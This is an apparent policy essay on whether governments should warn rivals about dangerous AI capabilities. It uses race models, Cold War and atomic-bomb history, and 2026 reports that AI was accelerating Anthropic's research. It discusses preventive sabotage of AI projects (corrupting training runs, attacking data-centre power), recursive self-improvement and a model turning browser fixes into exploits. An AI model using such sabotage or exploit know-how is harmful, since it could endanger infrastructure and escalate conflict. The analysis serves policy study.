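| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 0% | 42% |

On average, more knowledge means more danger, but the risk can be lower when teams know each other's capability than when they know only their own. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the average risk is 56 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they know both. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest sharing information when enmity and the importance of capability are low, and withholding it when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

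A government deciding whether to send a notice already knows what its own model can do, so it can't choose the safest row of the table. Its choice is closer to one between the second and third rows, where more knowledge raises the average risk by 9 percentage points in one example and lowers it by 14 in the other.

### What changes when luck matters

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies a similar race between two states but adds luck. Luck matters less when a number called decisiveness, *m*, is higher. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)). A lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 88 percent of the time when *m* is 10.

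They compare the same three information settings:

- When states know nothing about capabilities, even their own, the race is always at least as safe as when they know their own. Neither state can tell whether cutting corners would help it.
- When each state knows only its own capability, stronger states take more care. The danger comes from weak states that cut corners and win.
- When both capabilities are public, states that are far apart compete less, and states that are close cut corners to get ahead.

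Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in races where luck matters a lot, but it can be more dangerous in races where the leader usually wins. In the case the paper plots, it becomes more dangerous once *m*, which measures how much a lead matters, reaches 6. At that level, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time.

The two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest. The older model is the newer one without luck, and both papers find that ignorance is safest. They disagree about public knowledge because a small lead guarantees victory in the older model but only improves the odds in the newer one. States are less willing to risk a disaster by cutting corners when doing so only slightly improves their chance of winning than when it guarantees a win.

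Among the Cold War races that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate the results, their best case for disclosure is the long-range missile race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States built quickly in response. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a credible Soviet account of the true number might have prevented the race. But the build-up continued after the United States learned the truth, and by the paper's own figures it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

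The paper's example against openness is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Its public launch in October 1957 showed Washington that it was narrowly behind, and Eisenhower gave the delayed American programme higher priority. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's model, so they are a weak test of it.

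According to the paper, openness helps early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and secrecy is safer near the end. It is hard to say which stage AI has reached. Developers can predict some results well from smaller models, which suggests that luck now plays little part in the race. But other results surprise them, and an unexpected gain shows that luck still matters. By the paper's reasoning, warning a rival about such a gain is therefore less risky than warning it about a threshold that a developer reached on schedule.

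Neither model can show whether a warning would help a rival catch up, because both fix each side's capability at the start. They also leave out the main benefit of a warning, which is that the recipient can defend itself.

### Models in which rivals can respond

In two 2026 papers, economists treat the race as something that unfolds over time. The papers describe companies, but the economists think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

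*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When that danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can both hold back, even if neither can see what the other is doing. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

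If firms can hide progress until they deploy a model, one of them can build a lead before the other reacts. In this middle range, mutual restraint therefore holds only if firms can't hide progress for too long.

The formulas give the longest hidden period that restraint can survive. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. If getting ahead of safety brings disaster at a constant rate of 0.9, the limit is 0.61 units of time. If the rate is 0.6, the limit is only about 0.09, so when the danger falls by a third, the limit falls by a factor of about seven. The units are abstract and don't convert to months.

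On this account, a reliable promise to notify could slow the race because it shortens the time in which a rival could secretly pull ahead. The paper suggests that outside evaluators embedded in companies could do the same. But notification would slow the race only if both sides are already inclined to hold back and the notices cover progress in general. An occasional warning about one dangerous ability would leave most of a rival's progress hidden.

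The earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is less encouraging. In its model, a firm that stops can't restart, and the outcome depends on how quickly its rival finds out. If the rival finds out too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. Restraint becomes possible again once detection is fast enough. A slow or patchy warning channel could therefore be worse than none.

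There is also some experimental evidence on how people react to falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a two-person race. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but raised their risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

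The researchers' two preregistered predictions failed. Players took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Looking further, the researchers found that players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. So did players whose opponent had just chosen it, with odds roughly 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis.

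This conflicts with the idea that a rival relaxes when it learns it is far behind. But the finding about position is exploratory and had weak statistical support in some versions of the analysis. The experiment also did not compare informed players with uninformed ones, because every player could see the opponent's moves.

A rival that is behind may also be unable to do much damage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states racing for risky technology. In this model, a laggard that isn't very capable uses the technology only if it catches up. The same is true when the two sides are only moderately hostile. The risk in warning such a rival comes from any information that helps it catch up.

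### What Beijing can already work out

A warning can change a rival's behaviour only if it contains new information, and each side's position in the race is already partly public. Researchers regularly estimate how far the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, lag behind the best closed models, most of them American.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap between open-weight and frontier models in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On general ability, Raschka calculated on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model,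 was 177 days behind.

The estimates probably differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may tune their models to tests that anyone can download, so estimates based on those tests could make the followers look closer than they are.

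All of these figures compare released models, but companies also have stronger models they haven't released. The America First Policy Institute estimated that the best American internal models are about two months ahead of the public ones. If so, a three-month gap between public models could mean a five-month gap overall. Beijing would mostly learn about those extra two months from a notice about an unreleased model. American developers guard this information, and Anthropic redacted evidence about its research speed from METR's published assessment.

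Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that Chinese developers quite possibly have very good models in private. If so, an American warning would reveal less to China than Washington fears, and Washington would learn more than it expects from a Chinese warning.

Chinese companies may also learn about American models through distillation, as the NSA, the FBI and CISA alleged in their September advisory. According to Axios, Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot in February 2026 of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with Claude and of training their own models on the results.

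Moonshot denies that copying explains its progress. It says the gains in its K3 model came mainly from original changes to the architecture, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. He adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had tightened their defences against copying. This is some evidence that Chinese progress doesn't depend entirely on copying, though nobody outside the companies can say how well those defences worked.

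Whatever the truth about Moonshot, millions of answers from a model are far more useful to someone building a competitor than a one-page notice about what the model can do. A rival can learn from a notice which model is worth stealing, but the notice doesn't give it the access it would need to copy an unreleased model's outputs.

### Insight into the other side

Some former American officials favour talks on AI safety because the United States would learn from them. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in San Francisco in July 2026 that dialogue gives "visibility into where China is going" with AI and shows what succeeds and what fails. She also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue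 serves US security interests*).

The argument that talks could reveal China's weaknesses is a good one to make in Washington, where critics think talks only help China. But it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible. If they believe American officials will search every message for weaknesses, they'll send vague messages and search American ones the same way. For example, a recipient warned that a model can disable a certain type of water pump learns what to protect, but may also infer that the sender uses those pumps.

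A warning can also ease the pressure to race, because a government that sees a rival's failures has less reason to assume the worst, as the US Air Force did about Soviet missiles. But the state that sends the warning can't control whether the recipient is reassured or speeds up.

### The atomic bomb, 1944–1945

American and British leaders faced a similar choice in 1944. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was advising the atomic bomb project, urged them to tell the Soviet Union about it before the bomb was ready. He wanted to reveal the project's existence, but no technical details, to open talks on international control. He thought that if the Soviet government learned of the bomb only after its allies had built it, it would never trust them on the subject.

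Bohr's meeting with Winston Churchill in May went badly. Franklin Roosevelt seemed sympathetic in August, but in September the two leaders rejected telling the world about the project. They also called for inquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, gave a much more limited notice. On 24 July 1945, eight days after the first atomic test, he mentioned to Joseph Stalin at the Potsdam conference that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He didn't say that it was atomic or offer talks. By Truman's account, Stalin showed no special interest and said he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan.

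Stalin already knew about the atomic bomb when President Truman told him at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed a description of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. According to the memoirs of the Soviet marshal Georgy Zhukov, Stalin and his foreign minister talked that evening about telling their chief bomb scientist to hurry. Stalin made a much larger push in August, after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when he put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a greatly expanded programme.

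On 11 September 1945 Henry Stimson, the outgoing Secretary of War, sent Truman a memorandum proposing a direct approach to Moscow. The United States would offer to stop developing and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. Stimson thought it mattered less whether the Soviets needed four years or 20 to build a bomb than whether they would be willing partners by then. Negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he wrote, would increase their distrust. The cabinet split over the proposal ten days later, and Truman did not make the approach. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb a little under four years after the memorandum.

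This history doesn't show that warning a rival speeds up its work. Truman told Stalin almost nothing, and if his remark added any urgency, Hiroshima would have added far more 13 days later. Espionage probably helped the Soviet programme much more than any official statement did. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying saved the programme a year or two.

The history doesn't show that Bohr was right either, because nobody tried his plan. Stalin might have treated an early disclosure as an offer of partnership, or he might have expanded his programme in 1944 instead of 1945. The United States proposed international control at the United Nations in 1946 and the Soviet Union refused, but by then the Americans had used the bomb and the two sides were already falling out.

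Keeping quiet can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. Chinese officials could read the American AI companies' pause in cryptography research the same way.

The Manhattan Project also shows how fear of a rival's progress can drive a project. Albert Einstein, who had encouraged Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet the people running the project continued it, and kept taking risks, after it was clear that Germany would lose. As with the missiles, reassuring news about a rival came too late to stop a programme that already had money and momentum.

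### Notices that reveal less

Governments could agree on limited notices that help the recipient defend itself but reveal little about the race.

| Type of notice | Example | Does the rival learn its position? | Does it learn a method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard only | Expect automated attacks on this type of grid controller, and take these steps | Hardly | Perhaps some of the attack |
| Threshold | A model here has passed the agreed hacking threshold | Roughly | No |
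| Score | The model broke into 20 of 50 practice networks | Yes | No |
| Technical | This controller has this flaw, and here is the fix | Hardly | Most of the attack |

A technical notice can reveal how to break into a power grid without revealing anything about how the company trained its model. Such a notice is dangerous because criminals or soldiers might exploit the flaw it describes before everyone has fixed it, but it does little to help a rival's AI developers.

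The danger that a security fix will reveal the flaw it repairs has grown. An October 2026 report listed by Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A government that sends a fix to a rival should therefore assume that the rival can work out the flaw.

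However, capable attackers may not need the hint that a warning gives them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory paper on releasing AI models, argues that as AI greatly reduces the effort of searching for flaws, attackers will find them whether or not anyone discloses them. The defender's only head start is then the period when it has a newer model than the attacker. If that period lasts three to seven months, an early warning is worth much more than a late one, but it also gives the recipient more time to misuse what it has learned.

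A hazard-only notice is probably the best compromise for hacking. The American agencies publicly issued something close to one when they urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography without naming the weak algorithms. The sender could further hide its position in the race by waiting to report several findings together, or by sending a notice every month even with nothing to report, so that a message's arrival would not reveal a breakthrough.

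Less detail makes a notice easier to ignore. An official who reads that grid controllers are at risk, with no score and no evidence, may suspect a trick to make the country replace equipment that works. Japan's first test of GLM-5.3 also shows that even skilled evaluators can miss an ability without the right settings. The two governments could partly solve this by agreeing beforehand on what each hazard level means, so that the recipient of a short notice would know how much evidence supports it.

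Notices that describe only the hazard suit hacking and biology, where the sender can recommend a defence without revealing much about its model. The sender has no similar defence to recommend when it finds that a model can automate AI research, so a notice that leaves out the method and the sender's position in the race would contain very little warning.

### What would settle the matter

The disclosures of 2026 should provide some evidence. Anthropic announced the hacking ability of Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra in August. If warnings speed up rivals, Chinese developers should have shifted more money, computing power and staff towards hacking in the months after each announcement than towards abilities that nobody had announced.

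Release dates alone can't show whether warning a rival speeds up the race. Z.ai reported GLM-5.3's hacking ability one week after OpenAI's announcement about Astra, far too soon for one to have caused the other. The gap that Britain's institute measured narrowed between 2025 and July 2026, but copying, better chips or original research could each explain that. Company records or interviews with Chinese engineers would be much better evidence, but outsiders are unlikely to get them soon.

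Researchers could measure how decisive the race is by counting how often the developer that was ahead beforehand was the first to reach each past ability. If the leader came first 19 times out of 20, small leads matter a great deal, and the models imply that it is better not to reveal race position to a close rival. They imply that openness is better if the leader came first only 12 times out of 20.

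Researchers could also rerun the experiment with 338 players to test notices directly. Some pairs would see each other's position, some would be told only that the other player had found a hazard and how to guard against it, and some would learn nothing. If players who got the hazard message took no more risks than those who learned nothing, that would support limited notices. Former officials from both countries would be more informative players than volunteers, especially if some started three months behind.

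## Would a warning about automated AI research invite attack?

Suppose a Chinese company is three months behind an American one, and both improve their models at the same pace. The American company then hands most of its research to its models and doubles its pace. If the Chinese company carries on as before, it will be 15 months behind after a year, measured in progress at the old rate. If it also automates its research and doubles its pace, the gap stays at three months of old-rate progress, which it could now cover in six weeks.

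Most dangerous abilities don't widen a lead in this way. A rival that learns to break into power grids three months after the leader can still break into them. But if Chinese officials heard that an American company had automated its research, and weren't sure their own companies could follow, they might conclude that they had little time left to act. They could respond with a preventive attack, such as corrupting a training run, cutting the power to a data centre or, at the extreme, bombing it.

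### How Anthropic defines the threshold

Anthropic's policy defines this threshold as AI that could dramatically speed up research in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself as examples of these fields, but for now it tests only whether AI can speed up AI research.

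Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace the company's research staff. It is also met if the pace of progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the overall gain is ninefold, and a doubled pace would make it 81-fold. The baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.

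In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must work to double progress. Part of the progress comes from more computing power, which automation doesn't increase, so better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she put the speedup needed today at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

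### The crossing in November

Anthropic's public position changed a lot during 2026. In April, it attributed the unusual gains of Mythos Preview to causes other than automation and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two.

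METR, the non-profit evaluator, read the private version during an 11-week investigation at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed around 15 employees and took no payment. It studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

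METR found that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the usual disputes about trend baselines apply here too. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speedup to AI.

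Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

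METR published both documents on 5 November. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had already warned in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed a second amendment stating that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress.

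In a filing for investors, a company announced a possible disruption to the global balance of power. No foreign government appears to have reacted publicly. On the day of the filing, Bessent was in New York describing a channel for AI incidents. That channel would not have covered the announcement, because nothing had gone wrong. Trump and Xi met nine days later, and Xinhua's account has only a general reference to AI safety risks.

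That silence is weak evidence that such news is harmless. Chinese officials may have missed the filing, dismissed it as salesmanship by a company about to sell shares, or responded in ways nobody outside their government can see. A formal notice from the US government would also be harder to dismiss than a company's filing.

### OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's rivals could have the same speedup and announce nothing. OpenAI's highest level, judged only by pace, requires progress at about five times the 2024 rate. A company progressing 1.9 times as fast as before would be far short of that, and so would one at 2.8 times, the top of METR's interval. Such a company might have passed OpenAI's next level down, which is a model as useful to each researcher as a capable mid-career engineer working as an assistant. Google DeepMind's lower level has no numerical threshold, so the company could argue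 that it had reached that level or that it hadn't.

Neither company appears to have announced reaching its highest level. The red line that scientists proposed in Beijing doesn't settle the matter either, because it exempts self-improvement that people have approved.

### Why a declining state might attack

Political scientists usually explain attacks of this kind as the result of a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon pointed out that war destroys things both sides value, so there should usually be a peaceful deal that both prefer. One reason they may fail to reach it is that a state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival generously later, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is strong enough. The weakening state may fight even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in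 a few years. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately.

A simple example shows when a state gains by attacking. Two states divide 100 units of wealth and influence every year for ten years, in proportion to their power. Each has half the power today. One of them has automated AI research, and its rival expects to have only 10 percent of the power from the second year on.

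- If the rival waits, it gets 50 in the first year and 10 in each of the other nine, or 140 in total.
- The leader can try to buy peace by giving up its own share in the first year, which raises the rival's total to 190. It can't credibly promise more after that.
- If the rival goes to war now, it has an even chance of winning everything for ten years. That is worth 500 on average, minus the cost of fighting.

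The rival therefore gains from war if fighting costs it less than 310. If it expected its power to fall only to 40 percent, the leader could offer it 460 in total, and the rival would gain from war only if fighting cost it less than 40. The danger arises when power shifts so far and so fast that nothing the leader can offer today would make up for the rival's loss.

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either would probably lose more in a full-scale war than everything at stake in the example. The rival would lose less by attempting sabotage. Suppose it loses 150, counting likely retaliation, whether or not the sabotage works. If the sabotage works, power stays evenly divided, and if it fails, the rival ends up with 140 minus that loss. Sabotage is then better for the rival than the leader's offer of 190 if its chance of working is above 56 percent.

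States have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. American officials studied strikes on China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 and sounded out Moscow about acting together, then decided against it. They publicly announced that a Chinese test was coming about two weeks before it took place. But Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, choosing a date before the reactor started operating because a later strike could have spread radiation. A notice about automated research could prompt the same reasoning, since it gives the rival an idea of when its chance to attack will end.

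How much time a rival thinks it has depends on whom it believes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by forecasting that AI would probably surpass the best human research teams in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The forecaster among them who expected this soonest had previously given it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A Chinese planner who accepted these forecasts would think Beijing had months to act. One who gave more weight to the figure of 1.4 for all developers might think the whole industry was speeding up together, with China's companies not far behind.

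### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, no state makes a bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with little human help and the results compound.

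A state that felt threatened could start by spying, then covertly degrade a training run, then attack power or cooling systems through their software, and finally threaten to bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already in this position, whether or not anyone has announced a policy. To make the situation more stable, they want states to agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections so that rivals don't have to guess.

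Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the nuclear comparison that year in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state would have to strike first to stop a rival's AI development, which looks more like bombing a reactor than like deterrence. They also doubted that sabotage would reliably stop a programme that its owner could disperse or harden, and worried about how far the two sides would escalate.

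The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made a related objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Intelligence agencies can count chips and photograph data centres, but those checks may not reveal an advance in methods. An agency could miss a real recursion, or mistake an ordinary training run for one and recommend an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* that a line drawn at full recursion may come too late for anyone to act, so states would need an earlier line.

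The events of November support Arnold. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single step up with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration became hard to deny only once METR's chart included unreleased models. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outside researcher, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If specialists who follow the companies closely were this far off, a foreign intelligence agency without a spy inside could easily be too. An agency with a good spy might know more than the specialists.

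It is also unclear how long the effects of sabotage would last. Suppose the leader moves at twice the rival's pace, so its lead grows by a month every month. An attack that stops the leader's research for three months shortens the lead by three months, but the leader regains that ground within three months of restarting. Companies keep copies of their models, and their researchers would still know what worked. The cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges at Natanz, which came to light in 2010, destroyed about a thousand machines, and Iran replaced them within roughly a year. A state that relied on sabotage would have to keep attacking, and the risk of retaliation would grow each time.

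Defenders of MAIM can reply that sabotage doesn't need to work every time to deter, since a leader with a trillion dollars in data centres has a lot to lose. That may be right, and it would favour notices, because a threat to sabotage a particular kind of project is less likely to misfire if both sides know which projects are under way. But notices would also help the rival choose when and where to strike.

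### A notice can cause an attack or prevent one

The effect of a notice depends on what the rival already suspected. In the example above, suppose the rival isn't sure whether the leader has automated its research. If the leader hasn't, power stays evenly divided and waiting is worth 500 to the rival. If it has, waiting is worth 190. For simplicity, the example treats sabotage as always successful. Sabotage therefore leaves the rival with 350 either way, which is the 500 from evenly divided power minus 150 for the sabotage itself.

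| What the rival has heard | Chance it gives to automation | Value of waiting | Value of sabotage | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it suspects little | 20% | 438 | 350 | Wait |
| A notice that automation has begun | 90% | 221 | 350 | Sabotage |
| Nothing, but rumours worry it | 60% | 314 | 350 | Sabotage |
| A convincing notice that automation has not begun | 20% | 438 | 350 | Wait |

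The rival attacks if it thinks automation is more than about 48 percent likely. A truthful notice of automation therefore prompts an unsuspecting rival to attack, while a truthful denial stops a frightened rival from attacking. A government that sends notices only when automation has happened provokes attacks without using denials to prevent them.

The hard part for a leading state is convincing others that it has not automated its AI research. A state that had done so would have every reason to deny it, so a denial alone is unlikely to convince them. In December 2002, Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages stating that it had no banned weapons. Inspectors in the country found no stockpiles, and the central claim turned out to be true, but the United States and its allies still invaded the following March.

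Anthropic's August report makes the same problem worse for AI. A Chinese official who relied on the public version would have read that the speedup was below two, and could learn three months later that the company had privately thought it might be above two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". A rival could trust the next reassuring statement less even if nobody had lied. METR (2026) had already found that the company's February report on these risks did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

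### Pairing the notice with something else

Since a notice alone can make things worse, a government might add something that makes the news easier to believe or less threatening.

Inspection would make a denial more credible. METR's investigation is a possible model, because outsiders saw secret data and published their conclusions without most of the evidence. Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development, which is roughly what inspectors would need. But a rival's inspectors would most want the material that METR couldn't publish, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept the findings of a Californian non-profit. Inspection is also slow. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in that time a company moving at double its previous pace would have made about five months of progress at the old rate.

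Inspection also can't help if the news is true and alarming. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though it was under IAEA safeguards. Israel didn't trust Iraq's intentions, and a more accurate count of the uranium would not have changed that.

A pause addresses the shift in power itself. If the leader pauses before its lead grows, the rival has less reason to attack, provided it can verify the pause. Checking that a data centre isn't training a model may be easier than measuring how much AI has sped up research, though a company could try to hide a training run among ordinary work.

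Anthropic's recent pause differs because it applies to the general release of new advanced models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps towards them. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that these steps included the pause, which was meant to let safety and security measures keep up. The pause may well protect the public, but it does little to reassure a rival worried about models used inside the company to develop their successors, and it leaves foreign evaluators with less to test.

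Anthropic has separately promised to delay development if it has a model over this threshold, has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Competitors could reasonably doubt this voluntary promise. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and warning that the company would lose to rivals without it.

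Shared access would also reduce the shift in power. If the leader let the rival use its research models, or share in what they produced, and this kept the rival's share of power at 40 percent, waiting would be worth 410 in the example and the rival would no longer do better by sabotaging the leader. Handing over the model's parameters would make the access permanent, but it would give away the lead and double the number of places from which someone could steal them. Access through an online service avoids both problems, but the leader could switch it off, so the commitment problem would remain. Allies learned in June how quickly Washington can do that, and a rival would expect worse treatment.

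### Agreement first, or silence

Rival governments could instead agree on the rules before either has a warning to give. Each month, both would report the speed of their AI research, measured the same way, so that no single report came as an alarm. If either reached an agreed speed, both would have to take a set step, such as a meeting within days, an inspection, or a matching limit on automated research. A warning would then lead to a step the rival had already accepted, and the rival would know that it would get the same information in return.

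This is the most promising version, but there may not be time for it. The think tank Asia Society thinks the American and Chinese governments will need at least one to two years to set up a working arrangement on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* includes self-improving AI in the talks only in its most optimistic scenario. Neither government has a body that can evaluate a frontier model and commit the state to act on the result. On the American side, CAISI has most of the expertise but little authority. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the event might happen before either government can send the first agreed notice.

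Until then, there is a case for silence. In the example, it is the safest choice when the rival suspects nothing, and it reveals nothing about method or position. But it depends on keeping the secret, and thousands of people work at these companies, foreign intelligence services want to know what they are doing, and companies that sell shares have to disclose important risks to investors. Once a company has disclosed the fact in a prospectus, a government that stays silent leaves its rival to interpret that disclosure without an official explanation.

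A private message from Washington about Anthropic's crossing would therefore probably have added little danger. It might have helped by explaining that the company was describing expected progress and that no current model had met the threshold. But if no outsider suspects a breakthrough, the government would do better to have a pause or an inspection ready to offer before it sends anything, because a warning alone would encourage the rival to hurry without giving it any reason to wait.

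### Testing the fear of attack

Much of this argument rests on a toy calculation and on cases from nuclear history. METR or another evaluator could reduce some of the uncertainty by repeating the measurement at several companies in six months. If every developer has sped up by a similar amount, automation is not turning a small lead into a lasting one, and the reason for a preventive attack is weak. If Anthropic is working at four times its old pace while its followers are still near theirs, the fear of a lasting lead is justified.

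Exercises with former officials could test different kinds of notice. Some teams playing the rival would receive a bare notice that the other side had automated its research, some would receive the same notice with an offer of inspection or a pause, and some would hear only rumours. If the teams that heard rumours chose sabotage as often as those that received the bare notice, silence would look much less safe than it does in the example.

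Engineers could also run a trial at one large data centre. One group would try to hide a training run among ordinary workloads, and another would try to find it with only the access a foreign inspector might get. If the inspectors found it nine times out of ten, a government could send a notice together with a pause that its rival could check. If they found it only half the time, the rival would have little more reason to trust a promise to pause than a denial.
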